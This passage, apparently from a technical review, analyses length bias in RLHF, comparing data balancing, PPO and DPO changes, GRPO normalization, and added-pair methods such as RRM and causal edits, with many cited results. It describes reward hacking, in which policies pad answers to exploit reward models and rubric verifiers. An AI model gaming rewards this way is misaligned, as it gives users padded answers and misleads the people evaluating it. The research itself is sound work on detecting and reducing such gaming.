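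The type of data may partly explain this, since the experiment used the same kind of conversation as the two cases in which a substantial correlation remained after balancing. Length may be easier for a reward model to learn from short dialogue answers than from long technical ones. Training on RLCD, WebGPT and Stack with shuffled labels, using several random seeds for each, would test this.

Weaker evidence of the same kind comes from four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. The models tended to favor padded answers, even though their training data, from Skywork, showed no clear preference for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models can turn modest imbalances in their training data into strong preferences, but this data had no evident imbalance toward longer answers. The padded answers contained a few additional details, so the models may have been rewarding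 those.

### When reward models do not favor length

Reward models do not seem to have a strong built-in preference for longer answers, because such a preference should appear whatever the labels reward. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, the within-prompt correlation between length and reward was about −0.3. The network may find length easy to detect, but the labels can evidently determine whether a longer answer scores higher or lower. The balanced Stack model also learned useful features without also learning length.

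In preliminary experiments, Bu and colleagues found that reward models did not exploit length with every model and dataset. They think whether this happens depends on the combination of data, training method and architecture, and call for a systematic comparison. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) likewise found that some reward models favor length strongly and others only weakly, so its correction changed the strongly biased models much more.

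Existing comparisons of base models are incomplete. After balancing WebGPT, Bu and colleagues found correlations with length that varied somewhat with the base model, but all three were small compared with the 0.62 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues tried a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found slightly higher accuracy, but they did not report its correlation with length.

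## Do trained policies still write longer answers?

When preference data is balanced by length, some trained policies still write longer answers than their SFT models, but others write shorter ones. The length of a policy's answers depends on how much the reward changes with length and how far optimization pushes the policy in the rewarded direction, so even a small preference or penalty for length that remains after balancing can noticeably change the answers.

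### From a slight preference to a longer answer

Suppose an SFT model's answers to a prompt average 200 tokens, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation $s$ of 50. The reward model adds $w$ points for each token, and the rest of its score has nothing to do with length. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which shifts the whole distribution of lengths without changing its width:

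$$\text{new average} = 200 + \frac{w\,s^2}{\beta}$$

If $w$ is 0.001 and $\beta$ is 0.04, the average rises to 262.5 tokens, an increase of 31%.

This preference would be hard to notice in the reward model itself. Two random answers differ by about 56 tokens on average, which adds 0.056 points to the longer answer's reward, so the reward model predicts that the longer answer wins about 51.4% of the time. If the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of half a point, the within-prompt correlation between length and reward is 0.1.

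By the same formula, if each token lowered the score by 0.001 points, the average answer would shrink to 137.5 tokens. Optimization therefore also amplifies the slight length penalty that balancing can create.

The increase in length also depends on the amount of optimization. Tripling $\beta$ to 0.12 cuts the increase from 62.5 tokens to about 21. Tripling every score at a fixed $\beta$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by three, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, even though it changes neither the ranking of the answers nor the correlation with length. Best-of-n selection adds much less length. With a correlation of 0.1, picking the best of four answers adds about 5 tokens on average, and the best of 64 about 12.

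Real training runs usually stop before the optimum and cap answer length, and rewards rarely rise in a straight line. The calculation therefore predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

### What PPO gained from length alone

Singhal and colleagues calculated how much the reward rose among answers of similar length (the non-length reward gain) for all three of their datasets. Their policies were trained using reward models that had been trained on the original, unbalanced data.

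| Dataset | SFT length | PPO length | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The Stack result looks the best partly because answer length was capped. The models could write at most about 256 tokens, and the trained policy averaged 257, so almost every answer must have reached the limit. Answers could hardly get longer, so further gains had to come from other features.

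On WebGPT and Stack, the answers before and after training also overlapped little in length, so few length bins held enough of both for a good comparison. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong to make the lengths overlap more. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, so length still explained more than 80% of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

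They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

$$R(y) = 1-\left|\frac{|y|}{L}-1\right|$$

This reward peaks at a target length $L$ of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Judges built from OpenAI models then compared each policy's answers with those of the SFT model. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
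|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the trained reward models. Length alone does not explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the policy trained only on length won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens.

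Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty may lead the policy to lengthen answers by adding description rather than repetitive filler, which is improbable under the SFT model and therefore penalized. The RLCD results fit this explanation. Without the KL penalty, answers grew to 163 tokens but won only 51% of comparisons.

The comparison suggests that, by these judges' standards, the policy learned little of value from thousands of preference pairs beyond writing longer answers. But the judges may have favored length themselves, and a more careful evaluation might have found that the trained reward models improved the answers in other ways.

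### Restraining PPO

If PPO were the main cause of the growth, changes to PPO should be able to stop it. Singhal and colleagues tried four, while keeping the reward model and its training data the same:

- They rescaled the rewards by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation.
- They raised the weight of the KL penalty from 0.04 to 0.12.
- They replaced answers above a length threshold with other answers from the same batch, so that no update encouraged the long ones.
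- They added a term to the reward that falls as an answer gets longer.

| Model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Long answers replaced | 127 | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 |

In the failed runs, the reward did not rise during training. Every successful run still produced longer answers than the SFT model, although most of the growth disappeared on WebGPT. The stronger KL penalty made little difference on Stack and slightly lengthened the answers on RLCD. The judges preferred standard PPO's answers to every restrained policy's in 51% to 59% of comparisons, though some of the smaller differences were not statistically significant.

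Singhal and colleagues found that the share of the reward gain that came from length stayed about the same whichever change they made. They take this as evidence that the reward model is the main source of the bias. Their harmlessness experiment supports this, because PPO did not lengthen answers when the reward model slightly favored short ones.

Another possible remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, in the hope that their errors cancel out. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models shared some errors. Reward models trained on the same pairs could easily share a preference for longer answers, which averaging their scores would not remove.

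### Policies trained after balancing

Changing the preference data had a larger effect than changing PPO. The table shows average answer lengths after PPO with reward models trained on original and balanced data.

| Experiment | SFT model | Policy, original data | Policy, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, Stack | 203 | 257 | 148 |
| Singhal and colleagues, RLCD | 59 | 94 | 82 |
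| Bu and colleagues, WebGPT | 198 | 261 | 125 |
| Hou and colleagues, ChatGLM-32B | 305.6 | not reported | 379.6 |
| Hou and colleagues, ChatGLM-6B | 255.3 | not reported | 237.4 |

Singhal and colleagues do not report a policy trained on balanced WebGPT data. Their reward model for that data was barely better than chance, so it may have given too weak a signal for PPO to optimize.

On Stack, the average answer became 27% shorter than the SFT model's. In Bu and colleagues' repeat on WebGPT, it became 37% shorter. The two reward models had correlations with length of only −0.09 and −0.11, so these results resemble the earlier calculation with a slight penalty. They are also evidence of overcorrection, unless the SFT models' answers were already too long.

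RLCD was the dataset where balancing hardly changed the reward model. After balancing, the policy's answers still grew by 23 tokens, compared with 35 before.

### Were the shorter answers worse?

On Stack, the judges preferred the balanced policy to the standard one 57% of the time, even though its answers were 109 tokens shorter. Any bias toward longer answers among the judges would have lowered that figure. However, some of the advantage may have come from the length limit, because the standard policy's answers reached it and an answer cut off in the middle of a line of code is likely to lose.

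The balanced RLCD policy won 44% of comparisons with the standard policy. The SFT model won 37% against the same opponent, so the balanced policy kept about half of the improvement from PPO.

In Bu and colleagues' experiment, with GPT-4o as the judge, the balanced policy beat the unbalanced one in 25% of comparisons, lost in 45% and tied in the rest. It did worse on prompts where the dataset's chosen answer was the longer one, winning 20% and losing 56%. On the other prompts it was almost even, winning 30% and losing 34%, although its answers were on average less than half as long as its opponent's. The SFT model lost to the unbalanced policy more often than the balanced policy did, so training on balanced data still seems to have improved the answers while shortening them.

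Bu and colleagues also trained a policy with ODIN, which corrects the reward model instead of the data. This policy did better, and its answers stayed close to SFT length, averaging 206 tokens. It won 28% of comparisons with the unbalanced policy and lost 31%.

### Why tests of the reward model don't predict length

On the WebGPT test pairs, ODIN's reward model had almost the same accuracy and correlation with length as the one trained on balanced data. Yet the policy trained with it wrote answers 81 tokens longer.

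Singhal and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained a WebGPT reward model only on low-confidence pairs. Its scores correlated with length almost as strongly as the standard model's, but the policy trained with it wrote answers averaging 141 tokens, compared with 230 for the policy trained with the standard model.

Differences in points per token, which a correlation doesn't measure, could explain both cases. A reward model trained on pairs that are hard to tell apart may give all answers similar scores, so length earns little reward even if it predicts the ranking well. The policies may also have moved towards answers unlike those in the test set, and the reward models could behave differently on such answers. Neither paper reports points per token, so this remains a guess.

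### ChatGLM without a comparison

The ChatGLM results are harder to interpret. The 32B model's answers became 24% longer after PPO, while the 6B model's became 7% shorter. Hou and colleagues write that all their trained models produced longer answers than the SFT model, but their 6B PPO result contradicts this.

The paper does not report results for a policy trained without balancing, so we cannot tell how much, if at all, balancing limited the growth in the 32B model's answer length. It also does not give the width of its length buckets, and wide buckets could have left part of the length preference in place.

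Subtracting a reference answer's reward during PPO would not have removed it either, because this shifts all the scores for a prompt equally.

Some of the added length may have been worthwhile. In comparisons on 400 Chinese instructions, human raters preferred the 32B PPO model's answers 30% of the time and the SFT model's 15% of the time, with ties in the other 55%. Most of the improvement was in writing, role-play and knowledge questions, where fuller answers might help. In mathematics, PPO led by only two points.

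### DPO and the sum over tokens

DPO's implicit reward depends on how probable an answer is under the policy and under the reference model. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

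Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Longer answers have more terms in the sum. If the policy wrote the answer itself, the expected value of each term is a KL divergence, which is never negative:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\ge 0$$

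The expected total therefore rises or stays the same with each token the policy writes. If the terms are about as large in long answers as in short ones, the long answers score higher. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the average term is 0.05, another 200 tokens add one point, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 73% for the longer answer. For answers written by the reference model, the expected terms are zero or negative, so the same implicit reward could favor shorter answers.

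This length preference is not inevitable. If DPO fitted length-neutral labels perfectly, the per-token terms in longer answers would be small enough to keep the totals comparable. But the loss does not directly enforce this on answers outside the data.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* started from two models trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which chosen and rejected answers were almost equally long on average. Yet when one of these models ranked its own answers without the paper's length penalty, the best-scoring answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the worst-scoring ones.

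The paper suggests that human labels favoring verbose answers are the likely cause, but that does not fit well with the near-neutral data. The sum over tokens is a plausible alternative, because the model was scoring its own answers. Caution is warranted, though, because average lengths can match even when length predicts the labels on particular types of prompt, and comparing the best answer with the worst exaggerates any preference.

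An implicit reward that favors long answers does not by itself make a policy write them. But DPO's updates may also favor length, because the loss sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens without dividing by its length. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the update raises the probability of 300 tokens and lowers that of 100. Balanced data contains as many pairs in which the rejected answer is longer, but the two kinds of update may not cancel out. Raising the probability of a long answer tends to make similar long answers more likely, while lowering it frees probability that can go to any other answer, including other long ones.

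*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) claims to prove that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length. It proposes a variant of DPO that calculates the likelihood of an answer differently, which shortened outputs by 10% to 40%.

### Small differences in the data, large ones in the answers

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets in which the chosen answers were, on average, only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

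After DPO, the policy's answers were about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than most answers in the training data. Smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers. The policy doesn't write answers during standard DPO training, so no label could correct the extra length.

A policy can move further from the reference model without writing much longer answers. Park and colleagues added a penalty of $\alpha$ points per token to the DPO objective, which gives a pair more weight when its chosen answer is shorter and less when it is longer. With this penalty, policies trained at a low $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO at a high $\beta$, but they had moved further from the reference model and had win rates up to nearly 20% higher with GPT-4 as the judge. Their answers were still slightly longer than the SFT model's.

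Other comparisons differ on whether DPO lengthens answers more than PPO does. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD, less than PPO did in each case. ChatGLM's answers were longer after DPO than after PPO, averaging 410.9 versus 379.6 tokens for the 32B model and 427.5 versus 237.4 for the 6B model.

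In the ChatGLM comparison, Hou and colleagues used reward scores to select the answer pairs for DPO. They describe training the reward model on length-balanced data, yet the 6B model's answers still grew by 67%. So balancing the reward model's data is not enough to control length in a later DPO stage. The selected pairs could have been unbalanced themselves, so the result doesn't prove that DPO lengthens answers when trained on balanced data.

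### Newer models still get longer

Length growth also occurs in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode turned off. The reward came from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows average lengths and scores on two chat benchmarks before and after training.

| Model and benchmark | Length before | Length after GRPO | Score before | Score after GRPO |
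|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 | 2,343 | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 | 50.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 | 2,374 | 66.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

The reward model appears to be the Skywork Llama model that *One Bias After Another* tested. That model favored longer chat answers only slightly, but answers roughly doubled in length on Arena-Hard-Auto and more than doubled on AlpacaEval. The two papers used different prompts and answers, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the result again suggests that a weak length preference can make answers much longer.

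GRPO's way of comparing answers may contribute. It subtracts the group's average reward $\mu_R$ from each reward $R_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

Suppose four equally good answers receive 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 points, from shortest to longest. After normalization, the scores become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, the same as if the answers had received 5, 6, 7 and 8 points. Differences of a hundredth of a point therefore push the policy towards longer answers as strongly as differences of a full point would. In groups where quality varies, length accounts for less of the normalized reward, but its effect can still add up over many steps.

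Most of the additional length seems to have been unnecessary for the benchmark scores. Li and colleagues also tested GR³, a method that reduces the reward of answers that are long for their group:

$$\hat R_i=\frac{R_i}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reduction. Because the formula multiplies the reward by a factor, a poor answer gains little from being very short. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, Qwen3-8B averaged 1,178 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto, almost the same as before training, and scored 92.8. With ordinary GRPO, the model used twice as many tokens and scored 90.6.

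The same paper also reports training on mathematics, where rewards were based on verified answers instead of a preference model. After ordinary GRPO, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 25% more tokens on the MATH500 test set, but its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On AIME 2024, a harder set of competition problems, it wrote 16% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%. Answers can evidently get longer or shorter when the reward contains no learned preference for length.

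### Rubrics can reward longer answers too

Some developers now replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. Another language model, the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study rubrics in which every criterion has a positive weight, so the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

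$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The weight of criterion $k$ is $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. With ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets six scores 0.6. Adding two paragraphs that satisfy two more criteria raises the score to 0.8. Adding another paragraph that satisfies no further criteria does not lower the score, unless one of the criteria rewards brevity or relevance.

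Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. Even with their stronger verifier, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubrics preferred the original. The gains were mainly in completeness and in criteria met by including certain content, while conciseness, relevance and factual correctness declined. They found that these content criteria were associated with longer answers that make more claims, and with lower overall quality. They describe this evidence as correlational, so it does not establish that the criteria made answers longer.

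A weak verifier makes it easier to earn reward by adding text. When GPT-4o-mini checked the medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Across the four main runs, about a fifth of the mistaken credits went to answers that addressed the right topic but did not make the required point.

Balancing preference pairs cannot prevent this kind of growth, because the reward doesn't use them. The rubric would have to penalize unnecessary text, or developers would have to limit length separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) takes the second approach when training with rubric rewards. Its length penalty starts above 4,096 tokens and reaches 0.5 points at the 8,192-token limit. This discourages extremely long answers, but an answer can still grow from 500 tokens to 4,000 without penalty.

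## Does adding targeted pairs work better than balancing?

Singhal and colleagues made the only direct comparison, using WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. Adding pairs preserved the reward models' accuracy better than balancing did, but it removed less of the length preference on two of the three datasets, and the trained policies wrote longer answers. Later papers report larger improvements from added pairs, but they didn't test balancing on the same data.

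Some researchers build these pairs by matching a prompt with answers written for other prompts, and others have a language model edit an answer's length or content. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, keep the answer fixed and change the length the prompt asks for.

| Source | What decides the new labels | Policy's answer length measured? | Compared with balancing? |
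|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Which answer was written for the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| *RRM* | Which answer was written for the prompt, with a tie if neither was | Yes | No |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | The original label, kept after padding the rejected answer | No policy trained | No |
| *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* | A reward model's choice at equal length, or a rule that the unedited answer wins | Yes | No |
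| Cai and colleagues | Whether the answer fits the length stated in the prompt | Yes | Not among the baselines they name |

No person judges the new pairs in any of these methods. The labels come from how the pairs were made or from another model, so their accuracy depends on the assumptions behind them.

### New comparisons instead of fewer

Adding targeted pairs can supply comparisons that a dataset rarely contains, such as a concise answer against a padded version of the same content. Balancing can't do this because it only selects from comparisons that already exist.

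Adding pairs might help in the version of the earlier 1,000-pair bin where fair raters chose the longer answer 600 times because it was often better. Balancing that bin lowered the better answers' win rate from 70% to 61%. Suppose a developer instead keeps all 1,000 pairs and adds 200 in which the longer answer is only padded and loses. The longer answer now wins 600 of 1,200 pairs, so the data is as balanced as it would be after balancing. If the reward model can tell padding from useful detail, it can still learn that the better answers win 70% of the time. If it can't, the added losses teach it to score all longer answers lower, and the log-odds shift by the same 0.41 as under balancing.

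### Answers to the wrong prompt

Singhal and colleagues call their method random pairing. They take a prompt and its rejected answer, relabel that answer as chosen, and pair it with a chosen answer to another prompt, which they relabel as rejected. If the prompt asks how vaccines work, a mediocre answer about vaccines is labeled as better than a good answer about Canberra. They added 25% more data this way, and adding 50% gave similar results.

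| Dataset | Correlation, original data | Correlation, pairs added | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, pairs added | Policy length, original data | Policy length, pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 0.35 | 61.5% | 62.5% | 230 | 139 |
| Stack | 0.55 | 0.37 | 70% | 72.6% | 257 | 256 |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.43 | 80% | 80% | 94 | 112 |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose, whereas balancing had lowered it by seven to nine points. Some of this advantage comes from the unbalanced test pairs, which favor a model that keeps part of its length preference. On RLCD, random pairing also reduced the correlation much more than balancing did.

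Singhal and colleagues did not design random pairing to affect length, and it is not obvious why it does. The new pairs lean slightly against length because their rejected answers were chosen answers in the original data, which tend to be longer. But this can't explain much of the effect. Even if the new pairs favored the shorter answer as often as the original pairs favor the longer one, the RLCD accuracy of always picking the longer answer would fall only from 63.1% to about 58%. Full balancing lowered it to about 50% and hardly changed the reward model.

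The added pairs may work by training the reward model to score answers on relevance to the prompt as well as length, which would weaken the correlation between length and score. When Singhal and colleagues plotted the WebGPT model's confidence, the added pairs formed a separate high-confidence group, so they were evidently easy for the model to rank.

The correlation can fall in this way even if the model gives each token as much credit as before. On RLCD, it would drop from 0.67 to 0.43 if the credit per token stayed the same and the spread of scores grew by 56%. On WebGPT, the spread would have to double. This would help explain why the RLCD policy's answers became longer than the standard policy's even though its reward model had a lower correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues don't report credit per token, so the explanation is untested.

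Random pairing looks less attractive when judged by the trained policies than by the reward models. The judges rated the random-pairing and balanced policies about equally, preferring them to the standard policy 58% and 57% of the time on Stack and 44% of the time for both on RLCD. But the balanced policy's answers were much shorter, averaging 148 tokens on Stack and 82 on RLCD, compared with 256 and 112 after random pairing. WebGPT has no balanced policy to compare, but the random-pairing policy almost matched the standard one, winning 49% of comparisons with answers 91 tokens shorter. On all three datasets, the random-pairing policy's answers were still longer than the SFT model's.

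### A larger version with ties

*RRM*, from a team mainly at Google DeepMind, extends the idea to any feature of an answer that is unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. For each prompt, it combines the prompt's two answers with four answers from two other prompts drawn at random, which makes 14 new pairs. In eight of them, only one answer belongs to the prompt, and that answer is labeled the winner. In the other six, neither answer belongs to the prompt, and the pair is labeled a tie. A model that confidently picks the longer answer in a tied pair increases its loss, because the best prediction is 50% for each.

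Most of these pairs would be too easy to learn much from, so the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left about a third of the pairs tested, or about 1.7 million of some 4.9 million, which they added to the original 700,000.

In the original data, the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one in about 60% of pairs. Before filtering, the eight new pairs with a winner favor neither long nor short answers, since both of the prompt's own answers beat the same four answers to other prompts. The filter then keeps the pairs that the ordinary model got wrong. If that model favored length, many of these would be pairs where it scored a long answer to the wrong prompt too highly. This may be why the chosen answers in the final data are slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones.

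The researchers then used each reward model to select answers from Google's Gemma-2-9b-it and to label its answers for DPO. The table shows the AlpacaEval results, with lengths in characters and win rates against GPT-4.

| Method | Length, ordinary model | Length, RRM | Length-controlled win rate, ordinary model | Length-controlled win rate, RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 3,072 | 1,770 | 36.9% | 47.7% |
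| Best of 64 | 2,992 | 1,770 | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| DPO | 2,416 | 1,723 | 33.5% | 52.5% |

The uncorrected win rates also rose by two to five points, although the answers were much shorter. Selecting from 64 candidates instead of 8 raised RRM's length-controlled win rate by 15 points without adding length, so the additional selection must have rewarded something other than length. RRM's policies write shorter answers than the ordinary ones, but the main results don't include the original Gemma model's answer length, so they don't show whether training made the answers longer.

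Average accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, though accuracy fell on some kinds of task. It rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers suggest that superficial features affect mathematics and code less, so there was less to correct. That might explain why reasoning didn't improve, but not why it fell by four points.

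They also claim to prove that training on the enlarged data removes any causal effect of superficial features on the predicted preference. This seems too strong. A model could choose the only answer that fits the prompt, predict a tie if neither fits, and lean towards the longer answer if both fit. This rule agrees with every added label but still exploits length in the original pairs. The model would also favor longer answers when comparing a policy's candidates, because those usually all fit the prompt.

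In practice, the reward model evidently didn't fully learn this rule, since it selected much shorter answers. The researchers also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen answers and trained both RRM and an ordinary reward model on the altered data. RRM selected fewer answers with the phrase than the ordinary model did. The method can therefore weaken a bias that nobody has identified, which length balancing cannot do. But the tied pairs seem to matter little. Without them, the DPO policy's answers were one character shorter, and its length-controlled win rate was less than a point lower.

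### Padding the rejected answer

Cross-prompt pairs teach the reward model about relevance, and any effect on length is indirect. Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted length itself. They had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected answers in pairs from the Skywork data while changing nothing else, then labeled the original chosen answer as better than the padded one. This label is fairly safe because the rejected answer had already lost, and padding is unlikely to make it good enough to win.

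They made 1,000 of these pairs and used them to further train the four Skywork-trained reward models they had tested. Before this training, the models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of test pairs, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7%. The training lowered the models' share by 15.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 29.7), more than half of the gap. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

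The models' agreement with people on individual pairs is less encouraging. The share of pairs on which they disagreed with the human majority fell by only 3.4 percentage points, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. If a model switched from the longer answer to the shorter one in a random 15.2% of pairs, that alone would reduce disagreement by five points, because people preferred the shorter answer in about two thirds of pairs. The models chose longer answers less often, but there is no sign that they got better at recognizing when the longer answer was worse.

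The longer answer loses in every added pair, so this method could also overcorrect. It didn't for length, since the models still favored longer answers more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues did find overcorrection with lists. The models' preference for lists started out close to people's, and training against lists moved it away. Disagreement rose by 4.7 points, although this change too could be due to chance.

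Bharadwaj and colleagues also combined 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. The resulting models preferred the longer version 45.2% of the time, about the same as after training on length alone, and lost about 0.9% on RewardBench. This correction needs few added pairs, but they did not train a policy with the corrected models, so its effect on answer length is unknown.

### Separating wording from content

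In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee object that existing methods don't separate length from content, and that randomly made pairs are only loosely controlled. They create two types of pair. For the first, they make two answers the same length while preserving what each conveys. For the second, they keep an answer's length but make its content worse, for example by removing details or substituting wrong information.

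They began with 50,000 pairs from a large mixture of preference data, all with a longer chosen answer. GPT-4o-mini produced about 945,000 edits. The next steps work as follows for a long answer A that a reference reward model prefers to a shorter answer B:

1. Rewrite A at about the length of B, keeping its meaning, and call the result A′.
2. Ask the reference model to choose between A′ and B.
3. If it now prefers B, attribute its original choice to length, and add a training pair in which B beats A′.
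4. Add another pair in which A beats a version of itself that is equally long but has worse content.

A pair counts as length-biased when more than half of its edited comparisons reverse the choice, and 47% of them did. The final training set has 412,286 pairs.

The weak point is the label in step 3. A was the chosen answer in the original data, but the new label overrides that choice using the output of a three-billion-parameter model that the same procedure has just identified as biased. Kim, Oh and Lee assume that this model evaluates content properly once the lengths match.

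The corrected reward models don't seem to judge answers well. On Chatbot Arena pairs where voters preferred a clearly shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. The correction removed a strong preference for length, but random guessing would score 50%. On RewardBench, accuracy was 71.8% on ordinary chat and 33.4% on safety before the correction, and within three points of 50% in all four categories afterwards. Training only a small set of added weights, with the rest of the reward model frozen, left Arena accuracy almost unchanged at 24.8%.

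Surprisingly, the policy did well after PPO with the corrected reward model. Its answers to AlpacaEval's instructions were 46% shorter than the SFT model's, but its win rate against a Llama 2 chat model rose from 25.7% to 32.6%, and from 17.0% to 37.2% with length controlled. PPO with the uncorrected reward model had not lengthened the answers, so the correction shortened them rather than preventing them from growing longer.

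Brevity alone can't explain the higher win rate, because a policy trained with ODIN wrote answers of similar length but won only 11.3% of comparisons. The corrected reward model must therefore have learned something useful that the two benchmarks don't measure well. Part of what it learned could be to score an intact answer higher than a damaged one of equal length.

### How clean are the edits?

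An edited pair isolates length only if the rewriting model changes nothing else. This is harder when shortening an answer, because halving it will probably remove some of the information that Hu and colleagues found judges respond to. If A′ loses to B because A′ no longer contains a useful example, the change in the reference model's choice is justified, but Kim, Oh and Lee's procedure would still count it as length bias and train the reward model to prefer B.

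A classifier trained to recognize changes in meaning checked the edits and removed less than 1% of the pairs. We can't tell from this figure whether GPT-4o-mini is very good at making these edits or the classifier misses subtle losses of meaning.

The rewriting model also has its own style. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' added pairs, the rejected answer is always a GPT-4o rewrite, while the chosen answer is unedited. In both kinds of pair that Kim, Oh and Lee describe in detail, the edited answer is also the rejected one. A reward model could therefore fit these labels by learning to recognize edited text, without learning anything about length. This might be one reason Kim, Oh and Lee's corrected models do no better than chance on benchmarks where recognizing edited text would not help.

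Bharadwaj and colleagues guard against this problem in their test, where both versions are rewrites, but not in their training data. Developers could prevent it in training by rewriting both answers, or by making sure edited answers win as often as they lose.

Mathematical solutions are easier to edit cleanly, because the answer can be checked after a solution is shortened or extended. *One Bias After Another* does this to test reward models, and the same method could be used to make training pairs. However, the added steps may not make sense even when the final answer is correct, and most chat questions have no answer to check.

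### Stating the length in the prompt

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that the right length depends on context and that users should be able to specify it, whereas corrections for length usually assume that each prompt has a best length. The paper's prompt template adds a word limit to an ordinary instruction. If someone preferred a 200-word answer to an 80-word one, adding a 100-word limit reverses that preference without a new rating, because only the shorter answer meets the limit.

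With enough targeted pairs, longer answers win under some instructions and lose under others, so length alone no longer reliably predicts which answer is preferred. But a policy can follow every stated limit and still write too much when the user states none. Even stated limits are hard to follow precisely, which *LARFT* (2026) describes as a persistent challenge for language models.

Cai and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that models trained in the usual way learn length instructions quickly but often fit length at the expense of quality. Their alternative compares two prompts for the same answer:

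$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid y)=\sigma\big(r(x_1,y)-r(x_2,y)\big)$$

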